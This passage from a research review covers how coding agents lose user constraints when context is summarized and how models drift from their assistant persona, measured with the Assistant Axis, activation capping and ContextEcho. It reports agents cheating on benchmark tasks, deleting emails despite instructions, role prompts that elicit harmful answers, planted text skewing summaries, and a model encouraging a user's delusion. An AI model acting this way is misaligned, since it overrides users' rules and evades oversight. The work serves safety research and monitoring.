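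Constraints stated later were also more likely to survive summarization. In histories of tool use, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt kept 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distance from the request to summarize, which comes at the end. If attention to distant text does weaken, it could cause these omissions during compaction, but Wang and colleagues did not measure attention.

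They also tested whether the loss changes behaviour. For six of the constraints, gpt-oss-120b could answer freely or call tools. It complied in 73% of cases with the full history, in 32% after compaction and in 28% if it had never received the constraint. When the constraint came after the summary, compliance was 99.7%. Compaction removed nearly all of the instruction's effect, but the model still broke the constraint in about a quarter of cases with the full history. Gamage's prohibitions also weakened without compaction.

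Compaction could help weaker models. On questions with two possible answers, Qwen3-30B-A3B complied in 46% of cases with the full history and in 60% after compaction, although only 18.5% of the summaries contained the constraint. If it always complied when the summary contained the constraint and guessed otherwise, its rate would be 0.185 + 0.815 × 0.5, or about 59%. The constraint had almost no effect in the full history, since the rate without it was 44.5%. For a model that ignores distant rules, at least, a short context that sometimes contains the rule can therefore work better than a long one that always does.

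### Frontier agents on long tasks

Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on tasks that take hours and found that compaction did little harm to most scores. The agents had to reproduce machine-learning papers, rebuild command-line programs from scratch, or train small language models further. They all ran in OpenCode, which compacted the context at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens.

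Across this range, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. GPT-5.4 did no worse even in runs with 16 or more compactions. The older GPT-5.3-Codex was more sensitive. Its score for reproducing papers was about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above but 0.38 at 160,000, where compaction is most frequent. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rarely compacted, so its results are uninformative. The experiment had only a few tasks of each kind and two runs per task and setting, so it could easily have missed small effects.

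No other strategy clearly beat the default summary. The table gives the results for reproducing papers at the lowest threshold.

| Strategy | What it changes | Result compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning tool results | Replaces old results with a placeholder before any summary | About the same |
| Saving the full log | Writes the whole history to a file and tells the agent where it is | About the same for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4; GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to 0.24 |
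| Discarding reasoning | Removes the model's earlier working before the summary | GPT-5.4 fell from 0.59 to 0.43; the others did not |
| Smaller summarizer | Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the summary | GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to 0.18 and GPT-5.4 from 0.59 to 0.43; Opus 4.6 did not |

A complete log did not help. The file contains everything, but the agent will look in it only if it knows that something is missing. An agent notices a missing test result when it needs the result, but it can break a forgotten prohibition without noticing that anything is missing. Salle and colleagues measured only task scores for this strategy, so it is still unclear whether a log helps agents keep to their rules.

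Summaries preserved rules much less reliably than scores. In the program-building task, the agent must not copy the original program, use the internet, or derive its version from the original. These three rules appear once, in the first user message. The summarization prompt explicitly calls for constraints that should persist, but GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

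Later summaries omitted more rules. The first summary lacked 0.92 rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. About 69% of the rules survived the first compaction, and 36% were present after the tenth. If each compaction had independently kept 69%, less than 3% would have survived ten, so rules that make it into the first summary evidently tend to stay. The increase in omissions may be partly due to a change in the mix of models. At the lowest threshold, Opus 4.6 compacted about five times per run and the GPT models 15 to 28 times, so the later figures come mostly from models that lose more rules.

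Some agents did cheat, but they began before the first compaction, so a lost rule can't explain why they started. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating might instead cause the loss, because an agent that is already breaking a rule might be less likely to repeat it in its summary.

### How far the results conflict

*Governance Decay* and the benchmark study seem to reach opposite conclusions mostly because they measure different things. A benchmark scores the finished product, so losing a rule about how to make it doesn't necessarily lower the score. It could even raise the score, because an agent that no longer has the ban on internet access in its context might download the original program and pass more tests.

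Benchmarks of this kind also make compaction look safer than it is in interactive work. In these benchmarks, the goal is fixed, nobody adds instructions, and the agent's progress is in files that it can read again. In an interactive session, the user might mention in passing that the agent should leave a folder alone, and that instruction exists only in the conversation.

Salle and colleagues checked whether 269 user constraints from 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code survived in the next summary. The summaries kept 81% of them overall. They lost only 6% of requirements for what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of limits on what the agent could change. Wang and colleagues found that instructions about how to work survived least often.

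The studies disagree more about how much is lost.

| Study | Material | Rules still in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Chen | Histories of a few thousand tokens, very short summaries | 22% |
| Wang and colleagues | Inserted constraints, histories of 100,000 or 220,000 tokens | 17% |
| Wang and colleagues | Constraints from real software reports | At most 29%, depending on the method |
| Salle and colleagues | Three rules for building a program, first compaction | 69% |
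| Salle and colleagues | User constraints in real coding sessions | 81% |

Differences in summarizer strength and session coherence probably explain much of the range, since the lowest figures come from very short summaries, smaller models or stitched histories. The figure for real sessions is the best guide to ordinary coding work, but it covers only one compaction at a time, and a second judge estimated the loss at 24.5% rather than 19%.

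Neither study measures how often frontier agents on long, realistic tasks break a rule after losing it. The violations Chen shows occur in short tasks where the next request directly calls for the forbidden action. Salle and colleagues show that rules disappear from realistic sessions, but don't track what the agents did next. A lost rule may not lead to a violation, since an agent that loses a ban on deleting files will do no harm if nothing needs deleting.

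### Deletion and distortion

Suppose the user has told an agent to ask before deleting any file. A summary of the context might omit this rule, or distort it into something like "the user prefers to review deletions" or "the user has approved the cleanup". If the rule is omitted, the agent falls back on its trained habits, which may include asking, whereas a distorted rule gives it a reason not to ask.

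In *Slipstream*, Chen and colleagues found that omissions caused about 90% of the failures they traced to compaction. Distortions, alone or combined with omissions, caused the rest. In one distortion, a coding agent was supposed to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. In the summary, this became an instruction to remove the function everywhere, which broke the program. In a case that combined both problems, a web-research agent had correctly identified a performer as Tom Thumb, but the summary replaced him with someone else, and the agent then searched for the wrong person.

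Outright contradictions seem to be rare. Salle and colleagues found only 3 among the 269 constraints from real sessions. Weakened rules could be more common, because studies of whether instructions survive do not count them separately. The judge in Wang and colleagues' study accepted a paraphrase if a reader could still recognize it as an instruction for the session, so a slightly softened ban might pass. Surviving in some form is also not always enough. In two of their inbox sessions, the agent deleted emails even though the instruction was still in the summary.

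A similar problem affects long-term memory, where software condenses notes from several sessions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that condensing can keep a claim but drop its source's limits on using it. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing each memory with a label of its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

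The same paper suggests that constraints disappear because the context is rewritten, not because it is shortened. That fits distortion, since software that only drops messages can't turn a ban into a preference, but it doesn't fit deletion. In *Governance Decay*, keeping only the most recent messages led to violations in 38% of runs, compared with 26% for written summaries. A method that also kept the oldest message led to none, because the rule's original text stayed in the context.

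### Checking summaries and keeping rules out of them

One way to check a summary is to compare it with what the agent does next. This is normally impossible because the agent's next steps already depend on the summary. *Slipstream* makes it possible by letting the agent continue from the full context while another process writes the summary. A language model judge then checks whether the summary contains the facts and plans the agent used in those steps. If something is missing or wrong, the system repairs the summary before switching to it.

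Chen and colleagues tested this with two open models on coding and web research, and success rates rose in all 12 configurations, by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points. In a test on coding tasks, running the two processes in parallel without the judge did not produce a similar gain, so the improvement came from the judge's check. The judge rejected only 1.0% to 8.5% of summaries.

The overlap lasts only two to four steps on average. That is long enough to catch most errors that disrupt the current task, since at least 88% of those Chen and colleagues found appeared within three steps, but it is poorly suited to catching the loss of standing rules. If the agent spends the next three steps editing code, nothing it does will reveal that the summary has lost a ban on deleting files. The check therefore shares a weakness with the summary, as both are biased toward the agent's current task.

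Standing rules are safer stored separately from the summary. Constraint Pinning, Chen's remedy in *Governance Decay*, puts them back word for word after every compaction. This reduced violations to 0% in all seven models and took up about 47 tokens. The agents also completed 99% of permitted actions of the same kinds, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the context. Chen also found that text planted in the material an agent reads can influence what a summary leaves out. Pinning withstood basic forms of this attack but sometimes failed against a message that falsely claimed the operator's authority.

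Pinning requires recognizing which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message as it arrives and add lasting instructions to a list. The list then follows every summary. The model captured 90% to 95% of the constraints, and compliance on two-option questions rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Asking the summarizer to preserve constraints was much less effective. In the stitched chats, it raised constraint survival from 1% to 25% with one model and from 3% to 38% with another. However, the small model reads only user messages, so it would miss a company policy that the agent found in a document.

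Users can also withdraw instructions. If Yue had looked through the suggestions and told the agent to go ahead, her earlier instruction to wait would no longer have applied. The list that Wang and colleagues describe only grows, with no step for removing withdrawn instructions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes the same weakness in memory systems that only add entries. Once earlier facts had reversed, these systems did worse than no memory at all, while systems that revoked contradicted entries stayed accurate.

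## Drift seen inside the model: persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

An agent that has lost a rule may show no sign of it until the rule applies, and a change in persona can also go unnoticed for many replies. When a model's weights are publicly available, researchers can look for this change by comparing the model's activations from one reply to the next. These measurements help show whether persona drift builds up slowly or mostly depends on the latest message.

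### Extracting a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction in activation space that tracks a character trait, such as impoliteness. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Persona Vectors*. Lu and colleagues applied it to 240 traits in these steps:

1. A language model writes five pairs of system prompts for the trait. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait, and the other asks for the opposite.
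2. The model under study answers questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. A judge model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait, from 0 to 100. The researchers keep a trait only if at least ten pairs differ by 50 points or more.
4. They average the activations over all the tokens in the answers, separately for the two sides, and subtract the average for the opposite from the average for the trait.

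The two sides use similar questions, so the subtraction removes most of the topic's effect. The difference reflects the trait and anything that regularly accompanies it, such as shorter sentences.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the impolite answers average (4, 3) and the polite ones (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction scaled to length 1 is v = (0.6, 0.8). If a new reply averages (2, 1), its projection onto v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. On the same scale, the impolite answers average 4.8 and the polite ones −0.2, so the new reply falls between them.

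*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that Chen, Arditi and colleagues extracted seven vectors, including ones for evil, flattery and making things up, and found that the vectors also predict personality changes from fine-tuning. The vectors tended to shift together, so when one rises, other traits may have changed too.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted persona vectors at successive stages of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict raw text. In the open models OLMo-3 and Apertus, different traits already had distinct vectors at the earliest stage measured. The vectors then changed for a while before stabilizing. A model can therefore represent characters other than the assistant before anyone trains it to act as an assistant.

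### 275 roles and one main axis

Lu and colleagues worked mainly with whole characters rather than single traits. They chose 275 roles, including analyst, gamer, ghost and hive, and tested them on three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 answers. A judge model filtered out answers that did not show the role. The researchers then computed role vectors by averaging the activations separately for answers that fully adopted the role and answers in which the model still called itself an AI. This produced 377 to 463 vectors per model.

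They used principal component analysis to find the main differences between these vectors. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. In Gemma, 4 directions accounted for 70% of the variance among the roles, compared with 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama, all small numbers for vectors with thousands of dimensions.

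The direction along which the roles varied most had a similar meaning in all three models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at one end, and bard, ghost and leviathan were at the other. For any two models, the roles' positions along it had a correlation above 0.92. The models' default character was close to the evaluator end. On a scale where 0 and 1 are the two most extreme roles, it was 0.03 from that end, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearest end on the next nine directions.

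The Assistant Axis is a simpler version of this direction:

axis = average activation of default answers − average of the vectors for fully adopted roles

A high projection onto the axis means the model is close to its default assistant character. A low projection means it has moved toward other characters, but doesn't show which one. Lu and colleagues recommend this version of the axis because the main direction may not have the same meaning in every model.

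The axis seems to draw on characters that a model learns in pretraining. Lu and colleagues added it to the activations of two models that had no assistant training, then had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". Pushing the activations toward the assistant end made the models describe supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, more often and religious ones less often.

### Four kinds of conversation

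To study drift, Lu and colleagues had another language model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. They wrote 20 user profiles, five for each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophy about AI. One profile described a graduate student who struggles with perfectionism. Each profile had 20 topics, which gave 100 conversations per domain. They repeated the set with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user, in case the results came from one model's way of playing the user.

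For each turn, they averaged the tested model's activations over its reply tokens and projected the average onto the axis. Coding and writing conversations mostly stayed in the assistant's usual range, though Gemma drifted somewhat in writing when users asked for a particular voice. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, all three models moved well away from the assistant end with every simulated user. Llama moved furthest in philosophy.

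The tested model had no system prompt, so the dilution of an opening instruction cannot explain the drift. The coding conversations had the same turn limit as the others but produced little drift, which suggests that content mattered more than the number of turns. They are only a rough control for length, because the conversations ran freely and could differ in their number of tokens.

Lu and colleagues also instructed the simulated user to evoke "interesting persona behavior" in the model. They had people check that the transcripts read naturally, but this instruction may have made the simulated users more provocative than most real ones, especially in conversations about philosophy. The results show that drift can occur without a deliberate attempt to break the model's character, but not how common it is in ordinary use.

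A lower projection is also not always a fault. A good reply to a distressed person should sound different from a code review, which may explain some of the difference between domains. When Lu and colleagues measured the conversations along the main role direction instead of the axis, some therapy and philosophy conversations started low, as did some writing conversations, which later moved back toward the assistant.

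### The latest message or a slow build-up

A model might drift because each turn shifts its character slightly and the shifts add up. Or it might respond mostly to the latest message, and so shift when the user's messages change. Lu and colleagues used a regression to test how well the latest message predicts the model's position on the Assistant Axis.

*The Assistant Axis* converted 15,000 user messages into vectors that represent their meaning, then fitted two linear regressions to them. One predicted where the model's next reply would fall on the axis, and the other predicted how far that reply would move from the previous one. The first explained 53% to 77% of the variance (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), depending on the model, but the second explained only about 10%.

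The researchers grouped similar messages and found that technical questions, practical how-to questions, editing requests and tasks with clear limits kept the models close to the assistant persona. The models moved away from it after emotional disclosures, requests for a specific authorial voice, and messages that demanded they reflect on their own processes or asked what their experience felt like.

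In the regression, the latest message predicted the model's position along the axis better than it predicted the change in position. This is good evidence against a simple build-up, in which each message pushes the model a certain distance along the axis and the pushes add up. If that were happening, the latest message would predict the change better, because it would determine the latest push, while the position would also depend on all the earlier ones.

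The low figure for the change may look like evidence that messages have little immediate effect, but it is what we would expect if only the latest message mattered. The change between two replies depends on both of the messages before them, and the formula sees only one. Let R² be the share of the variance in position that the latest message explains, and let ρ be the correlation between the effects of successive messages. If the rest of the variance is independent noise, the latest message explains this share of the variance in the change:

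R²(change) = R² · (1 − ρ)² / [2 · (1 − ρ · R²)]

With R² = 0.65 and ρ = 0.5, the result is 0.12, which is close to the measured value even though this calculation includes no build-up.

The regression still does not rule out a slower accumulation of drift, because the user's message depends on the conversation so far. If the model has become more intimate over ten turns, the user's eleventh message will probably be more intimate too. That message then predicts the next reply partly because it reflects the earlier ones. Late messages in a therapy conversation may also differ from early ones, so a message's meaning may indicate how long the conversation has run. Lu and colleagues mention the dependence on context but do not try to separate it from the message's own effect.

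Adding the previous reply's position on the axis to the regression would show whether it predicts anything the message doesn't. A better test would be an experiment in which researchers send exactly the same message after an intimate conversation and after a technical one of equal length. If the replies fell at the same point on the axis, the history would matter little.

One of Lu and colleagues' case studies comes close to testing whether drift can be reversed. They told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its position on the Assistant Axis moved far from the assistant end. It moved further away when the user asked about the character's background, and back toward the assistant end when the user asked for practical explanations. After enough explanations, it was back in the usual range. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier harmful requests, but it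 refused the next one, for help getting a fake passport, in half of its attempts. The instruction to play the broker was still in the context, so its influence did not simply grow. But this is one conversation, and by then Qwen had also written several assistant-like replies that it could imitate.

### What carries over from earlier replies

The model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so one reply can affect the next only through the earlier text and the keys and values that the attention heads compute from it.

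Beckmann and Butlin looked for such carry-over in Qwen, using a conversation from Lu and colleagues' study in which the model comes to describe itself as conscious. They first kept the model near the assistant end of the axis while it wrote its replies, but did not intervene while it read the user's messages. During the user's messages, its position on the axis was nearly the same as in a normal run. The model therefore does not seem to keep its character at a fixed point on the axis while it reads. They suggest that the axis represents the user while the model is reading the user's messages.

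In a second experiment, they kept the text of the conversation but edited the stored keys and values for the model's earlier replies, shifting them toward the assistant end by about 15% in 16 layers. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten attempts without the edit and a language model in all ten with it. On 12 other questions, a judge model's score for how closely the answers matched the conscious-seeming character fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a 0 to 9 scale.

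This is direct evidence that activations from a model's own earlier replies can influence its current character, since the words in the context were identical. It resembles the relay path that Xiang measured, in which information reaches later tokens through the activations of the tokens in between. It also shows a possible mechanism for self-conditioning, in which a reply written in a new character leaves behind activations that make the next reply more likely to continue in that character.

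Beckmann and Butlin describe the experiments as preliminary, and the second does not show how much ordinary drift happens this way. Editing stored values is a form of steering, because any later token that attends to them takes in the added direction. The edit could therefore change the answers even if the model normally relied more on the user's words. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the latest message matters. It fits better with the idea that the model computes its position for each reply from the whole context, and that the latest message often has the largest effect.

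### Predicting harmful replies

Lu and colleagues tested whether a low projection predicts bad behaviour, which would make it useful for monitoring. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to create 2,750 opening turns at different points on the axis. After each, they asked 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. They then compared the position of the first reply with the share of harmful answers that followed.

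The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52 across the models, so position accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. Harmful answers very rarely followed replies near the assistant end, and followed replies far from it only in some roles. For example, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the models gave more harmful answers as the demon.

The projection is measured before the harmful question, so it is a forecast of the answer. But the model was assigned a role, and the role prompt stays in the context for the second turn, so the prompt may cause both the low projection and the harmful answer. The correlation is therefore weak evidence of how well the axis would predict harm in a conversation that drifts without a role prompt. For an operator, a high projection is stronger evidence of a safe answer than a low projection is of a harmful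 one.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues used the axis to keep models in character as well as to measure them. Activation capping sets a minimum for the projection in a layer:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation vector, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection, and τ is the minimum allowed projection. If the projection is above τ, the second factor is 0 and h doesn't change. If it is below τ, the method adds just enough of v to raise the projection to τ.

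Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), h = (1, 0.5) and τ = 2. The projection of h onto v is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, which is 1 below the minimum, τ. The method therefore adds one unit of v, which changes h to (1.6, 1.3) and raises its projection to 0.96 + 1.04 = 2. The part of h at right angles to v stays the same, so the method doesn't change what the model represents in those directions. If h already had a projection of 3, the method would not change it.

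Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, in the later part of each network. Lu and colleagues set the threshold τ close to the average for the default assistant. Some of the default assistant's own activations must fall below that average, so capping also changes activations when the model has not drifted.

They tested capping on 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the harmful question without a character. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama. This is a large reduction but far from a complete defence, since a model that gave harmful answers to 80% of the prompts would still do so for about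 32%.

The models' scores hardly changed on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some rose slightly. Lu and colleagues included the last because they suspected that capping might make models worse at it. They chose the layers and the minimum using the same prompts and benchmarks, so the reported trade-off is probably somewhat optimistic.

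The main test also concerns characters that a prompt imposes all at once. The evidence on gradual drift is a handful of case studies in which Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages with capping on. In one, a user came to believe they were uncovering a theory of AI sentience and mentioned that their family was worried. Without capping, Qwen told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind", but with capping it was more cautious and did not encourage the belief. In another, Llama endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognized signs of serious distress. These cases are encouraging, but because the user's messages were fixed in advance, they don't show how a user would have responded to the capped replies.

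### What steering shows about cause

Capping is a form of activation steering. Lu and colleagues also used a simpler form, adding the axis or its opposite to every token's activations. Qwen normally said Alibaba had developed it, even when a prompt told it to be an economist. When steered away from the assistant end, it said it had been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering produced mystical, theatrical prose, especially in Llama and Gemma.

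Only the activations changed, so this shows that moving a model along the axis can change the character it presents. A correlation alone could not show this, because the model's position on the axis might reflect a change in character without contributing to it. In Bigelow and colleagues' Bayesian model, this steering corresponds to changing the prior odds of a behaviour.

Steering does not show what originally moved the model. The split-softmax experiments had the same limitation, since a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. In a conversation about consciousness, the projection might fall because of the user's arguments, because the model imitates its own earlier replies, or both. Whatever the cause, capping would raise the projection and could improve the reply.

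Movement along the axis may not explain every change of character in a long session. *ContextEcho* tested this with Qwen, using about 3,000 tokens from a real coding session that had moved the model's projection away from the assistant end. The researchers steered it back along Lu and colleagues' axis at four strengths, from none to one and a half times the original shift. The projection recovered smoothly, but the model's answers did not return to its usual assistant manner. If anything, a judge model's scores for that manner fell slightly as the projection rose.

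The researchers tried only four steering strengths, too few to establish a downward trend, and steered only one layer, whereas capping needed several to have a useful effect. They also did not check whether steering made the text less fluent, which could have affected the scores. The result doesn't contradict Lu and colleagues' findings on harmful requests, but it means a healthy projection does not guarantee the usual behaviour.

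The coding excerpt is also a reason not to assume that coding is generally safe from drift. Coding kept models near the Assistant persona in Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, but those had at most 15 turns and no agent working through tool results, so the finding may not hold in sessions that last for hours.

### What one number leaves out

Projecting activations onto the Assistant Axis discards everything at right angles to it. Lu and colleagues found that all the main role directions together accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations during ordinary chat replies. Much of the rest presumably reflects the reply's topic and wording. But the axis measures distance from the Assistant character, not compliance with instructions, so an agent could drift into taking shortcuts or ignoring a ban on deletions without moving any further from that character.

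The Assistant Axis is also not the only direction that can separate the assistant from other characters. *Many Are My Names* (2026) built a similar direction and used it only as a measuring scale. The study used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, with only a few active at a time. Steering certain features moved the model the same way along the scale, even though some of them were almost inactive when the model was answering as the assistant. The researchers suggest that models may distinguish the assistant from a role partly through the same mechanisms that distinguish an assistant's reply from a story. The axis may therefore summarize many internal differences rather than act as a single switch.

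A direction can change its meaning during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates true from false answers. They fitted it on general yes-or-no questions, then replayed conversations in which a model makes unusual claims about its consciousness or about chakras (energy centres in some spiritual traditions). For each question, they subtracted the false answer's score along the direction from the true answer's. A positive difference means the direction still separates the two correctly.

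The difference stayed positive for general questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation, so false answers to those questions now looked truer than true ones. The model's own answers changed in a similar way.

| Replayed conversation | General questions, correct before | General questions, correct after | Questions on the topic, correct before | Questions on the topic, correct after |
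|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 99% | 95% | 86% | 36% |
| Chakras | 99% | 95% | 78% | 0% |

The model still got basic science right, so it had not simply become less accurate. A script written by another model had much the same effect as a conversation with Gemma, which suggests that accumulated text can change a model's representations whoever wrote it. The role did matter, since a science-fiction story on a related theme caused a much smaller change.

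In one script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the direction flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations follow the role the model is currently playing. This result, like the regression on user messages, fits poorly with a slow, one-way build-up of drift, although the two differed in topic and method.

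They also found that steering with the same direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. They did not test the Assistant Axis, so we can't tell whether its meaning changes in this way. Researchers extract the axis from activations on answers to single questions, which doesn't guarantee that its meaning stays the same throughout a long conversation. Anyone who wants to use the axis to monitor a long session should first check the model's behaviour late in the session to confirm that a high projection still goes with the usual assistant character.

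All these measurements come from open models. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they studied no frontier models, and the models they did study either had no reasoning training or had reasoning switched off. A reasoning model writes a lot of text before each reply, which might return it to its default character or reinforce a new one. Reasoning removed self-conditioning in the running-sum experiments, which suggests that it could help here too. But the model could recalculate the right answer in those experiments, and there is no equivalent right answer for a character.

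## Drift in real sessions of thousands of turns

*ContextEcho* tested how models answer questions late in real work sessions. Developers donated transcripts of their sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. The main session contains 1,242 user turns, or 9,643 steps counting every message from the user and the agent, and the software compacted its context six times. The first version of the study used three sessions. The current version uses 57, from 29 donors. Of these sessions, 48 are software work, and most of the rest are research or manuscript writing.

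### Questions on a discarded copy

To keep their questions out of the session, the researchers copied the context at a chosen step, asked the model a question in the copy, recorded the answer and discarded the copy.

Each question came after a short message telling the model to set the coding task aside. The main results use five questions, including "What's your favorite programming language and why?" and one about whether the model ever gets tired of helping with bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers from 0, for stating a preference outright, to 3, for disclaiming personal preferences. It was not told which context each answer came from.

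The same questions also followed a length-matched control, which had the same number of characters and turns as the real text but consisted of mock-Latin filler. The drift gap at step t is

Δ(t) = average score after the filler − average score after the real session

Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.23 after the filler and 1.40 after the real session, a gap of 0.83. A positive gap means the session moved the model away from its usual register, the hedged, impersonal way assistants tend to talk about themselves.

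In most of these tests, the model read only about 30,000 characters of the session, or roughly 7,500 tokens. A measurement at step 8,800 therefore shows how a model responds to an excerpt from late in a session, not to all 8,800 steps. The researchers repeated part of the study with uncut contexts and found the same pattern.

### Results for 23 models

The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models, and in all 17 the real session lowered the score. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.00, but the researchers measured it at only one step. They averaged the other 22 models over 12 steps and found gaps from −0.15 to 0.83. Neither the developer nor the use of reasoning predicted the size of the gap. On five simple factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, 21 of 22 models showed no gap, so the session had not made the answers worse in general.

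Claude Opus 4.1 was an exception, with a gap of −0.05, and the researchers call this an important open question. This may be partly because the model had little room to drift. It scored only 0.88 after the filler, so it was already stating preferences without any coding session. Llama 3.3 70B is a better example of stability, since it scored 2.62 after the filler and 2.65 after the session.

The researchers also measured four Anthropic models at the start of the main session, with 25 answers per context at each step. The table shows the drift gap.

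| Model | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 25 | Step 100 | Step 500 | Step 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.24 | 0.12 | −0.12 |

Sonnet 4.5 drifted from the first message, Haiku by step 5 and Sonnet 4.6 by step 25, while Opus 4.1 never drifted. The margins of error are around 0.4 for the three models that drifted, so Haiku's gap at step 1 could be zero, and the differences between steps 100 and 1,500 could be noise.

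Compaction had almost no effect on drift in Claude Sonnet 5, whose drift gap changed by an average of −0.03 across 169 compactions in the 57 sessions. However, in the main session the researchers measured drift again only 100 steps after each compaction. Drift appears early in most of these models, so by then the agent had done enough new work to bring back any drift that the summary had removed. The result shows that compaction gives no lasting reset, but it doesn't rule out a short one.

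Recent models still differ widely. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, GPT-6 had almost none and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between.

### Where the session hurt and where it helped

A model that names a favourite language does no harm, so the researchers also tested for a failure that could break software. They told models to output one shell command with no introduction or formatting, and a program checked the result. Compliance was lower after real sessions than after filler, by 17.5 percentage points in Opus 4.1, about 20 in Sonnet 4.6, 38 in Sonnet 4.5 and 53 in Haiku 4.5. Models from other developers mostly complied, though several wrote much longer answers after real sessions than after filler.

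Opus 4.1's register didn't drift at all, but it still broke the format more often after a real session than after the filler, and its answers were typically seven to ten times as long. Loss of the usual register therefore can't be the only reason for the broken formats, even though both appeared after the same sessions. The effect also depended on how much freedom the instruction left. When Sonnet 4.6 had to output an exact string, such as a given line of JSON, the session made no difference.

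The session did help models reproduce the agent's next tool call, such as a command to run. The researchers chose 25 points at which the transcript recorded such a call. They gave three models either the preceding 3,000 tokens of the session or an equally long piece of a GPT session on a different task, and scored how well the details of each model's next call matched the recorded one. The agent's own session raised the score by 0.15 for Sonnet 4.6, 0.19 for Mistral Small and 0.22 for Kimi K2.6. These figures exclude points where the model failed to produce a usable call with one or both contexts. Counting such failures as zero reduces the gains to between 0.07 and 0.14, and only Kimi's remains statistically significant.

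For Sonnet 4.6, the gain was 0.32 when the preceding text concerned the same type of task and 0.02 when it didn't. The benefit evidently came from file paths, error messages and other details of the work, not from the change in register. An operator who clears the context to remove drift would also lose those details. Pakhomov and colleagues found a similar drawback when they edited errors out of an agent's history.

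### Does the drift gap measure drift?

The most basic doubt is about what the score measures. The researchers say it measures register, not a hidden character. Answers to questions such as "Who are you?" barely changed, and the models still identified themselves as AI assistants. Stating a preference can also be a sensible response to the context. One reply that scored 1 recommended Python because of the session's project. After a page of mock Latin, the model has no project to base a recommendation on, so some of the gap may reflect more useful answers in the real sessions.

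The judge is also a language model, and the size of the effect depends on which model is used. In the 57-session study, Sonnet 5's average gap was 0.165 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. When the researchers had models from five families score the answers, the average gaps differed in sign, and combining the Sonnet and GPT judges gave a result indistinguishable from zero. But every judge found more drift in Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Simple counts of hedging phrases, first-person preferences and paragraph breaks also separated the two kinds of context in the main session. So there is good evidence that some models change register, but a gap of 0.2 on this scale means very little.

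The main session came from Claude Code, so most of the 23 models read a transcript that another model had written. The experiment therefore shows how readily a model adopts the register of text it didn't write, but not whether it would drift as much over its own session. Adding 25 Codex CLI sessions makes the result less dependent on Claude's style, but the source still matters, because Claude Code transcripts caused about twice as much drift in the same model.

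With three sessions, the study could have reflected the habits of three people. The larger collection mostly addresses this concern, because no donor contributed more than 9% of the sessions analysed, though many donors come from one professional network. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects also shifted the register about as much as the original did. The shift seems to depend on the context containing real agent work, regardless of project or order.

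### A reminder of about 80 tokens

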